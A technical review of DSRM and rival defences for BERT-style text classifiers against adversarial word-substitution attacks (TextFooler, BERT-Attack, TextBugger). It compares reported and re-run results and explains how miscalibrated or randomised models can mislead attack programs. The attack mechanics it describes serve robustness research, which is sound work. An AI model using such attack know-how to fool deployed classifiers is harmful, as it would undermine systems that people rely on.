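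Even with good groups, reweighting may not be enough, because the samples within a group can change too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that modest changes in how minority samples are split between training and testing can severely harm existing methods. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem with and without group labels.

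Plain KL weights also have a use unrelated to groups. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) apply them within each batch and cap them to limit the effect of outliers. This takes no more computation than ordinary training. They report gains of 1.94 points for BERT on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes SST-2 and QNLI, and 1.01 points for an image classifier on ImageNet.

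These gains are in ordinary accuracy, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect them. If the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ is the variance of the sample losses and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a typical allowance for the difference between the training loss and the loss on new data. Worst-case reweighting with a small radius is therefore a way to avoid overfitting. If DSRM improves clean accuracy, or evens out its test losses, this could be the cause.

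### Why altered inputs are a separate problem

None of these experiments attacked a classifier. Michel's 2021 thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, lists poor performance on subpopulations and sensitivity to changed words or characters as separate failures, and uses distributionally robust optimization only for the first. Hu and colleagues similarly say that f-divergence sets can protect against reweighting of the data, while Wasserstein sets can protect against adversarial examples.

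Like DSRM's weights, an f-divergence set of any radius covers only inputs in the training data, so it leaves out nearly every sentence that TextFooler would generate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) makes the same criticism of both methods by Michel and colleagues, even though the 2021 method includes a model that could generate new sentences.

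Wen and Yang let the adversary adjust a diffusion model, which generates new samples by gradually removing noise. They limit the adjustments by requiring the model to still reconstruct the original data well. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) proposes a similar limit. Using a diffusion model lets the adversary go beyond existing samples, but it requires training on generated inputs, which loses the main advantage of DSRM. Wen and Yang also distinguish their aim, better performance on shifted data, from generating adversarial examples.

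The two kinds of robustness can overlap if the training data already contain inputs that resemble attacked ones. For instance, some customer reviews are full of typing errors. If a classifier does badly on these reviews, giving them extra weight could make it better at handling misspelled words, which might help against TextBugger. It would help less against synonym swaps, unless the training reviews also contained the unusual synonyms. Whether clean data contain enough such inputs to matter depends on the dataset and the attack.

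A Wasserstein set avoids the problem of missing inputs, but training a model to lower its worst-case cross-entropy over the set doesn't necessarily lower its robust error, the worst-case share of errors. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that worst-case loss and robust error rank all models in the same order on all datasets only if the loss is essentially the 0-1 loss, up to rescaling and a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't have this form, and its worst-case value can be lower for a model with almost 100% robust error than for one with none.

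For example, suppose there are two classes and 100 samples, and neither model's output changes anywhere within the perturbation budget around a sample. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 50.1% on every sample. It makes no errors, and its loss is 0.691. Model B gives the correct label 49.9% on 99 samples and nearly 100% on the last. It gets 99 samples wrong, but its loss is lower, at 0.688.

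Models this close to the borderline on every sample are unusual, and the theorem proves only that bad cases exist. But Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower worst-case cross-entropy had the higher worst-case classification error. They estimated both quantities using an attack.

A sufficiently low worst-case cross-entropy still guarantees a low error rate. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so the error rate can't exceed the loss divided by 0.693. A worst-case loss of 0.069, for example, allows at most 10% errors. DSRM's original objective combines a Wasserstein set with cross-entropy, so a low exact value would give this kind of guarantee, but exact values could still rank two mediocre models in the wrong order.

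## The authors' experiments with DSRM

Gao and colleagues found that DSRM made BERT-base much harder to fool on all four datasets they tried. DSRM beat every rival defence in 11 of 12 comparisons and took about three times as long as ordinary training. These results are good evidence that the trained models resist three standard attack programs, but much weaker evidence that they are robust because of a worst-case distribution, since no experiment separates the choice of weights from the other effects of the training procedure.

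### Models, data and attacks

The datasets were SST-2, QNLI, IMDB and AG News. Gao and colleagues trained each model for eight passes over the data with three random seeds and averaged the results. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, using the default settings of TextAttack, a public library of attack programs. On SST-2 they attacked the whole test set of about 1,800 sentences, and on each of the other datasets they attacked 1,000 texts. They write in the main text that they selected these texts randomly, but in an appendix that they used the first 1,000 for IMDB and AG News. The difference would matter if a test file were sorted by class.

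For each method, the authors averaged the "best three checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but didn't explain what "best" meant. If they chose the checkpoints by robustness on the test texts, all the reported accuracies are somewhat too high.

They compared DSRM with seven other training methods: ordinary training, PGD, FreeLB, FreeLB++, TAVAT (on every dataset except QNLI), Flooding-X, and InfoBERT, which adds two terms to the loss to make the model rely on stable features of the text.

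### Accuracy under attack

The table gives accuracy in percent. The adversarial training column shows whichever of PGD, FreeLB, FreeLB++ and TAVAT did best in that row.

| Dataset | Test | Ordinary training | Best adversarial training | Flooding-X | DSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Clean | 93.1 | 93.6 (FreeLB) | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| | TextFooler | 5.7 | 14.3 (FreeLB++) | 28.4 | 32.8 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.9 | 11.7 (FreeLB++) | 25.3 | 27.2 |
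| | TextBugger | 28.2 | 37.4 (FreeLB++) | 41.9 | 44.2 |
| QNLI | Clean | 90.6 | 91.1 (FreeLB++) | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| | TextFooler | 5.8 | 16.4 (FreeLB++) | 25.6 | 27.6 |
| | BERT-Attack | 3.5 | 21.4 (FreeLB) | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| | TextBugger | 10.9 | 30.2 (FreeLB++) | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| IMDB | Clean | 92.1 | 93.2 (three tied) | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| | TextFooler | 10.3 | 45.3 (FreeLB++) | 45.5 | 56.3 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.3 | 39.9 (FreeLB++) | 37.3 | 54.1 |
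| | TextBugger | 15.8 | 54.1 (TAVAT) | 62.3 | 67.2 |
| AG News | Clean | 93.9 | 95.2 (TAVAT) | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| | TextFooler | 28.6 | 51.5 (FreeLB++) | 42.4 | 62.9 |
| | BERT-Attack | 17.6 | 41.8 (FreeLB++) | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| | TextBugger | 45.2 | 56.4 (PGD) | 62.2 | 69.4 |

Across the 12 attack rows, DSRM leads the best adversarial training method by an average of 11 points. Its lead over Flooding-X is smaller on the datasets with short texts, averaging about 3 points on SST-2 and 4 on QNLI, compared with 11 on IMDB and 20 on AG News. InfoBERT comes second on IMDB against TextFooler (49.6%) and BERT-Attack (47.2%).

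DSRM's one loss was to FreeLB and FreeLB++ on QNLI under BERT-Attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this to lower clean accuracy, suggesting that DSRM misclassifies a few samples that would have survived the attack. But its clean accuracy is only 0.6 points below FreeLB's, so this could explain at most 0.6 points of a 1.0-point gap. A better explanation is chance, since sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points with 1,000 texts and an accuracy near 20%. DSRM's narrowest wins over Flooding-X, by about 2 points, deserve the same scepticism, especially since the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between seeds. The leads on IMDB and AG News are much larger than this error.

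Gao and colleagues take DSRM's larger gains on IMDB and AG News as a sign that it estimates the inner maximum better, but FreeLB++ shows a similar pattern. Against TextFooler, FreeLB++ gained 35 points over ordinary training on IMDB and 23 on AG News, but only 9 on SST-2. DSRM's lead over FreeLB++ under that attack is largest on SST-2, at 18.5 points, compared with about 11 on each of the other two datasets.

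A few entries in the full results can't be right. For PGD on AG News under TextFooler, the paper gives an accuracy under attack of 36.8% and an attack success rate of 68.2%. These add up to 105%, but the sum can't exceed 100% because an attack can't both fail and succeed on the same text. DSRM's entry for QNLI under TextFooler combines 27.6% accuracy with a 65.4% success rate, which implies that the model classified only 80% of the texts correctly before the attack, not 90%. Neither error changes the ranking.

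### Figures from other papers

Many of the comparison figures seem to come from earlier experiments. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary training, PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT on AG News with the same three attacks. Their 12 accuracies under attack and 12 query counts are identical to those in the DSRM paper, even though they attacked 500 texts after 10 passes of training, while Gao and colleagues describe 1,000 texts and 8 passes. The AG News accuracies and success rates for Flooding-X also match those that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) measured on 800 texts in *Flooding-X*.

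Gao and colleagues write that they reproduced the rival methods from public code. It is more likely that they copied these rows, since the three papers share a co-author. Copying published results is common and not necessarily unfair, but it means that DSRM and its rivals weren't always tested in the same way.

Four papers from Fudan University each introduce a new method and report the accuracy of BERT-base on SST-2 under the TextFooler attack. One method is WETAR, the reweighting method of Xu and colleagues, in the version that regenerates its adversarial held-out sentences during training. Another is Xi's EarlyRobust, which trains adversarially for a fraction of one pass through the training data to find the parts of BERT that matter for robustness. It then removes the other parts, resets the remaining weights and trains normally.

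| New method in the paper | Ordinary training | FreeLB | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRM | 5.7 | 8.5 | 32.8 |
| WETAR | 5.6 | 8.5 | 29.6 |
| Flooding-X | 10.8 | 15.4 | 34.9 |
| EarlyRobust | 17.9 | 29.4 | 28.8 |

The new methods' results are all within about 6 points of each other. FreeLB's results range from 8.5% to 29.4%, although it is supposedly the same defence each time. In the run by Xi and colleagues, FreeLB comes within 4 points of DSRM. A claim such as "DSRM beats FreeLB by 24 points" therefore depends heavily on whose FreeLB results one uses.

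Liu and colleagues also report better results for Flooding-X on SST-2 than Gao and colleagues do, and Liu's results beat DSRM's under all three attacks. But Liu's undefended model was also more robust, and DSRM gained more over its undefended baseline. QNLI allows a cleaner comparison because the two papers' undefended models are about equally accurate under attack. There, Liu's Flooding-X and DSRM nearly tie under TextFooler (27.9% and 27.6%), Flooding-X does better under BERT-Attack (26.2% against 20.4%), and DSRM does better under TextBugger (37.1% against 29.5%).

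On IMDB, EarlyRobust reached 63.8% under TextFooler and 63.0% under BERT-Attack, 7 and 9 points above DSRM, though it did slightly worse than DSRM under TextBugger. Gao and colleagues cite Xi's paper as a model for their set-up but leave EarlyRobust out of the comparison. Xi's ablation also bears on their conclusion that adversarial samples "are not necessary" for better robustness. When Xi and colleagues removed EarlyRobust's brief adversarial phase, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 63.8% to 6.4%. Adversarial examples may not be necessary in general, but a small number of them can evidently improve robustness a lot.

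Because of these discrepancies, an outside re-run of DSRM, which the next section covers, is worth more than another reading of the original tables.

### Clean accuracy and the size of ε

DSRM had the lowest clean accuracy of all the methods on SST-2, QNLI and AG News. Gao and colleagues looked into this by training models with $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2. They don't name the dataset, but the scales of their plot fit only the SST-2 results. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.2. Beyond that, accuracy under attack keeps improving while clean accuracy falls. The values they recommend, 0.8 to 1.5, are well above 0.2, so the main results favour robustness over clean accuracy.

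They argue that DSRM reaches this turning point earlier than ordinary adversarial training. In their account, ordinary adversarial training still includes the clean distribution, so the model can keep fitting the original samples. DSRM reweights the samples, so the training data no longer match the test data.

A mismatch is a reasonable explanation, and reweighting towards rare groups also lowered average accuracy in Michel and colleagues' experiments. But a mismatch doesn't explain why clean accuracy rises at first. The link between small-radius reweighting and a penalty on the variance of the losses explains the rise better, since such a penalty reduces overfitting.

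The claim about an earlier turning point is harder to defend, because FreeLB's budget is a length in embedding space and DSRM's isn't. A turning point at 0.2 on one scale can't be compared with one at 0.6 on the other.

It makes more sense to compare how much clean accuracy each method loses per point of robustness gained. On SST-2 under TextFooler, FreeLB++ gained 8.6 points of robustness and lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy, while DSRM gained 27.1 and lost 1.6. DSRM therefore lost more clean accuracy per point of robustness, which fits the mismatch explanation. But Flooding-X gained 22.7 points and lost no clean accuracy, so most of DSRM's robustness gain is possible without that loss.

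IMDB doesn't fit the explanation well, because DSRM's clean accuracy there was 1.3 points higher than ordinary training's. Gao and colleagues suggest that the trade-off sets in later on complex datasets, but they also count AG News as complex, and DSRM lost accuracy on it. Every other defence also beat ordinary training on IMDB, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, so the undefended model may have been weak. Liu and colleagues report 95.0% for ordinary BERT on IMDB, compared with 92.1% here.

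A direct test would be to record the weights during training and check whether the model gets worse on the kinds of text whose weights fell. Gao and colleagues don't report the weights.

### Training time

Gao and colleagues timed one pass over the training data on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, averaging three runs. The table gives the times in seconds, with the multiple of ordinary training time in brackets. They didn't time QNLI.

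| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 227 | 371 | 816 |
| DSRM | 607 (2.7) | 1,013 (2.7) | 2,744 (3.4) |
| TAVAT | 829 (3.7) | 1,439 (3.9) | 2,811 (3.4) |
| FreeLB | 911 (4.0) | 1,558 (4.2) | 3,151 (3.9) |
| PGD | 1,142 (5.0) | 1,980 (5.3) | 4,236 (5.2) |
| FreeLB++ | 2,278 (10.0) | 3,802 (10.2) | 5,348 (6.6) |

The advertised reduction in time of "up to 70%" is relative to FreeLB++, the slowest method in the table. DSRM took 73% less time than FreeLB++ on SST-2 and IMDB, but only 49% less on AG News. It took 47% less time than PGD on SST-2, 49% less on IMDB and 35% less on AG News. It took 2% less time than TAVAT on AG News.

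The timings leave out Flooding-X, which took 272 seconds on SST-2 in Liu's experiments, compared with 260 for ordinary training. EarlyRobust is also fast, because it trains a smaller network. On IMDB, Xi and colleagues found it 12.6 times as fast as PGD, while DSRM is about twice as fast as PGD.

The training times are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. On IMDB, each DSRM step should process a batch of 8 reviews twice and 32 held-out reviews once. That is 48 reviews for every 8 in ordinary training, before counting the extra backward pass through the first gradient. DSRM should therefore take at least 6 times as long as ordinary training, but the measured time is only 2.7 times as long. This may be because graphics cards process large batches more efficiently than small ones, or because the code does less computation than the published algorithm describes.

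A user would also have to choose $\varepsilon$, and the best value depends on the task, according to the paper. On SST-2, one pass with each of the four recommended values takes 2,428 seconds in total, slightly more than one pass of FreeLB++. Adversarial training also has settings to tune, including the number of search steps.

### Missing controls

DSRM needs comparisons with other weights to show that its own weights are responsible for the robustness. Random weights with the same spread would show whether any disturbance of the training has a similar effect. Weights based only on each sample's loss would test the closed-form rule, which takes much less computation. Equal weights with the same total would show how much of the robustness comes from larger training steps. The paper includes none of these comparisons, although Ren and colleagues had tested both random weights and a rule that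 picks high-loss samples.

There is already some evidence for a simpler explanation, that DSRM works by preventing overfitting. DSRM kept training and test losses closer together than ordinary training did, and its test losses were more even, as could happen with any method that prevents overfitting.

Flooding-X is designed to do that. It sets a floor $b$ for the training loss $J$ and minimizes $|J-b|+b$, so the optimizer lowers the loss when it is above the floor and raises it when it is below. Liu and colleagues show that a step down followed by a step up nearly cancels out, leaving a small step towards parameters where the gradient is smaller, so that the loss changes less when the parameters change. This procedure doesn't estimate an adversarial loss, but in Gao's results for TextFooler, Flooding-X achieves 84% of DSRM's gain over ordinary training on SST-2, 91% on QNLI and 77% on IMDB.

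On AG News it achieves only 40%, so preventing overfitting in this way is not enough to explain DSRM's result there. WETAR did almost as well as DSRM under BERT-Attack (57.5%) and TextBugger (68.8%), but was 8.5 points behind under TextFooler. WETAR's held-out data included adversarial sentences, so the two methods differ in more than their weighting rules, but similar accuracies from opposite rules are another reason to want the random-weight control.

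### Attacks adapted to the defence

All three attacks in the DSRM experiments use the model's output probabilities to decide which words to change, so a defence can look strong just by making those probabilities uninformative. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) demonstrated this with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentences from film reviews. It divided a trained model's class scores by a small constant before converting them to probabilities, which leaves every prediction unchanged but pushes the model's confidence close to 100%.

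Accuracy under TextFooler, again with TextAttack's default settings, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. The attack looks for words whose removal lowers the model's confidence, but removing a single word now rarely lowered it. The adversarial examples still existed, and most of the apparent gain disappeared when Raina and colleagues let the attacker rescale the scores. The illusory gain of 36.5 points is larger than DSRM's gain under TextFooler on SST-2, QNLI or AG News.

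Extreme overconfidence probably doesn't explain DSRM's results. A model that is nearly certain of everything has very large losses on its mistakes, which doesn't fit the even test losses that Gao and colleagues plotted. But too little confidence can also disrupt attacks. When Raina and colleagues flattened the probabilities to almost exactly 50%, accuracy rose by only 3 points under TextFooler but by 12 under DeepWordBug, a character-level attack. Gao and colleagues don't report how confident their models are, and they didn't try rescaling the scores.

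The authors report that attackers needed more queries against DSRM. For TextFooler, the average rose from 89 to 154 on SST-2 and from 922 to 2,215 on IMDB. This doesn't establish that DSRM is more robust, because an attack also makes more queries when the model's probabilities guide it poorly. It would be more informative to test DSRM's models on sentences that already fooled the undefended model, which requires no guidance from DSRM's probabilities, and to run PGD on their embeddings. PGD would also give a lower bound on the embedding-space adversarial loss that the method is supposed to estimate.

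### Limitations the authors acknowledge

Gao and colleagues mention three limitations. They worked mainly with common benchmarks for adversarial defence, which could introduce confounding factors, and they suggest trying MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. In Liu's experiments, Flooding-X raised accuracy on MRPC under TextFooler only from 6.4% to 19.9%. Gao and colleagues also hope for more accurate and efficient estimates of the adversarial loss. They don't know whether DSRM suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines late in training even as it improves on the training data.

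They don't discuss model size. Every DSRM result comes from BERT-base, so the experiments can't show whether the gains would hold, shrink or grow in a larger model.

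## Independent tests of defences trained on clean text

At least two other teams have re-run DSRM, and both found much smaller gains than Gao and colleagues reported. On IMDB, the gain in accuracy under attack was about a third of the original. On AG News, one re-run found no gain and the other found a small one. Flooding-X, which came close to DSRM on short texts in the original tables, did even worse in later tests. Some newer methods that also train only on clean text score much better, but part of their advantage probably comes from misleading the attack programs.

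### Two re-runs of DSRM

Both teams that tested DSRM were also promoting a defence of their own. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests DSRM in an appendix. Its own method, AdvFooler, adds random noise to a model's internal representations whenever the model answers a query. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares DSRM with its own method, which trains a model to represent clean and adversarial sentences in similar ways. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy under attack of undefended BERT-base, then of BERT-base trained with DSRM.

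| Dataset | Attack | Gao and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues | Formento and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 28.6 → 62.9 | 36.8 → 38.0 | 30.4 → 37.4 |
| | BERT-Attack | 17.6 → 58.6 | 46.5 → 45.9 | 45.8 → 48.8 |
| | TextBugger | 45.2 → 69.4 | 35.2 → 36.5 | 41.4 → 47.6 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 10.3 → 56.3 | 11.9 → 26.0 | – |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.3 → 54.1 | 8.9 → 26.2 | – |
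| | TextBugger | 15.8 → 67.2 | 9.2 → 25.7 | – |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.7 → 32.8 | – | 11.4 → 27.4 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.9 → 27.2 | – | 31.6 → 41.6 |
| | TextBugger | 28.2 → 44.2 | – | 2.8 → 11.0 |

Hoang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, so each of their AG News scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. All three AG News differences are smaller than that standard error. Formento and colleagues attacked 500 texts after a single training run, which makes their scores somewhat noisier. Their gains on SST-2 are about half the original gains, but still too large to be explained by the choice of texts.

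The re-runs limited the attackers more tightly than Gao and colleagues did, who left the attack programs at their default settings. Hoang and colleagues let the attackers change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% in an IMDB review. Formento and colleagues also set a 30% limit, and both groups capped the number of queries. These limits probably explain much of the rise in the undefended model's accuracy under BERT-Attack on AG News, from 17.6% in the original to about 46% in both re-runs.

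Tighter limits on the attacker can shrink a defence's gain, because they leave fewer successful attacks to prevent, but they shouldn't lower its score. A model that withstands a strong attacker on 58.6% of texts should withstand a weaker one at least as often, yet DSRM scored only 45.9% and 48.8% against the weaker attacks. The limits therefore make the AG News discrepancy harder to explain.

The TextBugger rows are less comparable than the others. Formento and colleagues ran the original version of TextBugger, which finds similar words using standard GloVe word vectors. The version in the TextAttack library uses vectors adjusted to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. The original version can choose from more words that change the meaning, which may be why undefended BERT scored only 2.8% on SST-2.

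### DSRM against adversarial training

The re-runs also change DSRM's ranking. In the tests by Hoang and colleagues, FreeLB beat DSRM on AG News by 6 to 12 points, depending on the attack. On IMDB, FreeLB's score was slightly ahead of DSRM's under TextFooler (28.9%), level under TextBugger (25.8%) and behind under BERT-Attack (21.8%). Hoang and colleagues write that DSRM is more robust than FreeLB on IMDB, but their figures support this only for BERT-Attack.

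Formento and colleagues compared DSRM with the stronger FreeLB++. On SST-2, DSRM did better under TextFooler (27.4% to 16.8%), BERT-Attack and TextBugger. On AG News, FreeLB++ did better under every attack, including TextFooler (52.8% to 37.4%). Gao and colleagues had found the reverse pattern, with DSRM helping most on the more complex datasets, and took this as a sign of good estimates.

The original AG News comparison with FreeLB++ may also have tested the two defences under different attacks. Gao and colleagues report the same accuracies for FreeLB++ under TextFooler and BERT-Attack as the 2021 benchmark that introduced it. That benchmark let attackers change at most 30% of the words. If Gao and colleagues copied its figures and attacked DSRM with default settings, as they describe, the difference would have favoured FreeLB++, so it can't explain DSRM's large lead.

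### Why the results differ

The clipping threshold in DSRM's code, which limits the loss, is one likely cause. Formento and colleagues write that the threshold in the original paper and code did not improve accuracy under attack. They raised it to 50 for SST-2 and AG News, which in practice removes the limit, since a loss of 50 would require the model to give the correct label a probability of about $10^{-22}$. The algorithm then changed the sample weights at every step, and robustness improved. On MR, a threshold of 50 made DSRM ineffective, so they used 0.5 instead.

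This clarifies part of the DSRM paper's description. The threshold seems to act as a limit on the loss, and at the published values it apparently leaves some batches unchanged. The range of 0.8 to 1.5, which Gao and colleagues say works well in all their experiments, didn't work for this team on any of its three datasets.

Hoang and colleagues don't report which threshold they used. If they kept the original one, we would expect no gain on AG News given Formento's experience, and they found none. The gain of 14 to 17 points on IMDB fits less well, although the best threshold may differ for long reviews.

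Researchers with a competing method also have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival one. That is a fair objection to Hoang's result, which takes up a few lines of an appendix. It is a weaker objection to Formento's, because that team changed the threshold to help DSRM, extended its training to 10 passes over the data on SST-2 and AG News and 50 on MR, and kept the best-performing version of the model. They describe DSRM wrongly in places, classing it with methods that perturb embeddings, but they evidently worked from the published code. Their training on MR took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, close to the 2.7 times that Gao and colleagues measured on SST-2 and IMDB.

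That timing covers seven passes. At the same speed, 50 passes of DSRM would take longer than the seven passes of FreeLB++ in the same comparison, so DSRM loses its advantage in computation if it needs 50.

Formento and colleagues also tested DSRM on RoBERTa-base. On MR, it raised the model's accuracy from 12.0% to 25.2% under TextFooler and from 33.2% to 39.8% under BERT-Attack. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 20.0% under TextFooler and stayed at 32.6% under BERT-Attack. DSRM therefore seems to make models somewhat harder to fool, in more than one laboratory and on more than one model, but the very large gains on IMDB and AG News remain unconfirmed.

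The results for clean accuracy were also less favourable. Gao and colleagues found that DSRM raised clean accuracy on IMDB by 1.3 points, but Hoang and colleagues found a drop from 92.1% to 91.1%.

### Flooding-X in later tests

The results of Flooding-X, which keeps the training loss from falling below a set floor, vary even more than DSRM's on SST-2 under TextFooler:

| Test | Undefended BERT-base | Flooding-X |
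|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, who introduced it (2022) | 10.8 | 34.9 |
| Gao and colleagues (2023) | 5.7 | 28.4 |
| Wang and Lin (January 2025) | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| Wang and colleagues (July 2025) | 6.3 | 4.1 |

The two tests from 2025 share a lead author, so they aren't fully independent of each other. Even so, one found a modest gain and the other a small loss.

Results on other datasets are similar. Wang and Lin tested Flooding-X with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four datasets. Under TextFooler, it raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 4 points and lowered RoBERTa's and DeBERTa's by about 1 point. Wang and colleagues tested BERT on six datasets and found almost no change on average.

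The amount of training may explain some of this. Gao and colleagues list 67,000 training examples for SST-2, while Wang and Lin list 6,920. Both are standard versions of the dataset, and the larger one includes labelled fragments of the sentences. Gao and colleagues also describe eight passes over the data, compared with four in Wang and Lin's tests, so their models would have processed about 19 times as many examples. Flooding-X has no effect until the loss reaches the floor, so a short run gives it little time to work.

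However, the results also differ on MRPC, where the training set should be about the same size in every test (roughly 3,700 pairs). Liu and colleagues raised accuracy under TextFooler there from 6.4% to 19.9%. Wang and Lin raised it from 2.3% to 7.5%, and Wang and colleagues from 2.3% to 5.0%. Accuracy rose in all three tests, but the gain was again much smaller outside the original paper.

Wang and Lin argue instead that a floor under the loss prevents a model from learning intricate decision boundaries, and that Flooding-X is too blunt because it treats all examples alike. But label smoothing also treats all examples alike, and it beat Flooding-X for all three models on SST-2 and MR. Wang and Lin also point out that in 2023 Zhu and Rao had already found flooding ineffective against attacks.

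These re-tests weaken the suggestion that DSRM and Flooding-X both work by preventing overfitting. That suggestion came from the original DSRM experiments, where Flooding-X achieved most of DSRM's gain on three of the four datasets. If Flooding-X has little effect in general, its strong results there also need an explanation. Neither 2025 comparison includes DSRM, so only the original paper tests the two methods side by side.

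### When confidence misleads the attack

A model can also score well because it is badly calibrated, as the overconfident DeBERTa model did. Its confidence then doesn't match how often it is right, which can mislead an attack.

Suppose a model scores the correct class of a film review 4 points above the wrong class, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. Deleting "film" reduces the lead to 3 points (95.3%), and deleting "awful" reduces it to 1 point (73.1%), so the attack tries replacing "awful" first. If all the model's scores are multiplied by 20, the leads become 80, 60 and 20 points, and all three probabilities round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The attack can then no longer use the probabilities to rank the words, although any replacement that flipped the answer before would still flip it.

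Raina and colleagues found that training can cause this by accident. An adversarial training method from image classification made their DeBERTa model almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, and they traced this to a step that rescales the gradients to a standard length. When they added only that step to ordinary training, accuracy under the TextFooler attack on film-review sentences rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. Adding it to PGD training raised accuracy from 19.9% to 58.0%.

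They propose a simple check:

1. Take some labelled validation texts and find the number $T$, called the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy when you divide the model's scores by it.
2. Attack the model with its scores divided by $T$.
3. Test the altered texts on the original model.

The rescaling doesn't change any prediction, so the check only makes the model's existing weaknesses easier to find. The accuracy of the two models with rescaled gradients fell to 18.8% and 17.7% after the check, which eliminated their apparent gains.

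Calibrating on clean texts works less well when a model has too little confidence. Raina and colleagues' underconfident model had an accuracy of 32.2% under DeepWordBug, and calibration barely changed it. When they then searched for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, accuracy fell to 22.0%, close to the ordinary model's 20.1%. Reusing texts that had fooled an ordinary model also exposed some of the false robustness, but less than rescaling did.

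DSRM isn't among the defences they tested, and none of the three teams that ran DSRM reports doing this check. Hoang and colleagues measured calibration for ordinary BERT and AdvFooler, but not for DSRM. DSRM's even test losses make extreme overconfidence unlikely but don't rule out unusually low confidence. Anyone with a trained DSRM model could do the check with little effort, since it requires fitting one number and running the attacks again.

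### High scores from high temperatures

The best clean-data results in Wang and Lin's benchmark show why the check matters. They come from high-temperature training, the fast temperature-scaling method that Raina and colleagues introduced. It divides the model's class scores by a large temperature during training, so the model must push them further apart to fit the labels. With a temperature of 10, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 6.6% to 41.6%, a larger gain than even DSRM's original paper reported.

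But a model trained this way has inflated scores. If it learns to give a label a 90% probability when its scores are divided by 10, the undivided scores give that label a probability of about 99.99999997%. Unless someone rescales the scores before the attack, the attack runs against an overconfident model like the one in the film-review example.

Raina and colleagues knew this, so they calibrated their models first. On the film-review sentences, high-temperature training then raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, a real but moderate gain of 8 points. Wang and Lin used the same model and dataset (under its other name, MR) and found a rise from 9.9% to 47.8%, but they describe no calibration before the attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the temperatures differed (200 and 10), but much of the 38-point gain is probably only apparent. Wang and Lin credit the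 method with countering false robustness, but it can do this only if the evaluation includes the rescaling.

Their benchmark also gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Wang and Lin propose a variant that adds half of the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, to the fixed temperature of 10. With two classes the entropy can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. Yet accuracy under TextFooler differed by up to 4 points between the variant and the fixed temperature, so gaps of that size between defences probably mean little.

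### Randomness as a defence

Random answers can also mislead an attacker. AdvFooler deliberately adds noise that differs with every query, so the attacker gets unreliable information about which words matter. On AG News, AdvFooler had 50.1% accuracy under TextFooler, 12 points higher than DSRM in the same tests.

Hoang and colleagues then tried an attack that repeats each query and averages the answers. With the usual number of queries, the attack ran out of queries before it could finish, and AdvFooler's accuracy rose to 70.2%. With ten times as many, accuracy fell to 41.0%, against 36.8% for the undefended model in the ordinary test. AdvFooler's lead over DSRM shrinks to 3 points on this measure. Slowing an attacker is useful if a service limits queries, but it doesn't make the model classify altered sentences more accurately.

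### PURE

PURE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their July 2025 paper, changes the model's architecture and leaves the training data and loss alone. A language model's last layer produces one vector for each token. PURE finds the direction that accounts for the most variation among a sentence's token vectors and removes it from all of them. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$, and $v_1$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the operation is

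$$X \leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

For example, suppose a sentence has two tokens with vectors $(2,2)$ and $(4,-1)$. The squared first coordinates sum to 20, the squared second coordinates sum to 5, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero. The main direction is therefore along the first coordinate, and removing it leaves $(0,2)$ and $(0,-1)$. The method then adjusts the token vectors with an attention step that has no trainable parameters, averages them into one sentence vector, and passes that to the classifier. Training proceeds as usual with these steps in place.

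Wang and colleagues reason that token vectors cluster around a few dominant directions, which gives an attacker a predictable way to push a sentence across the decision boundary. Spreading the vectors more evenly should remove that weakness. They approximate $v_1$ with a fast method that starts from random vectors.

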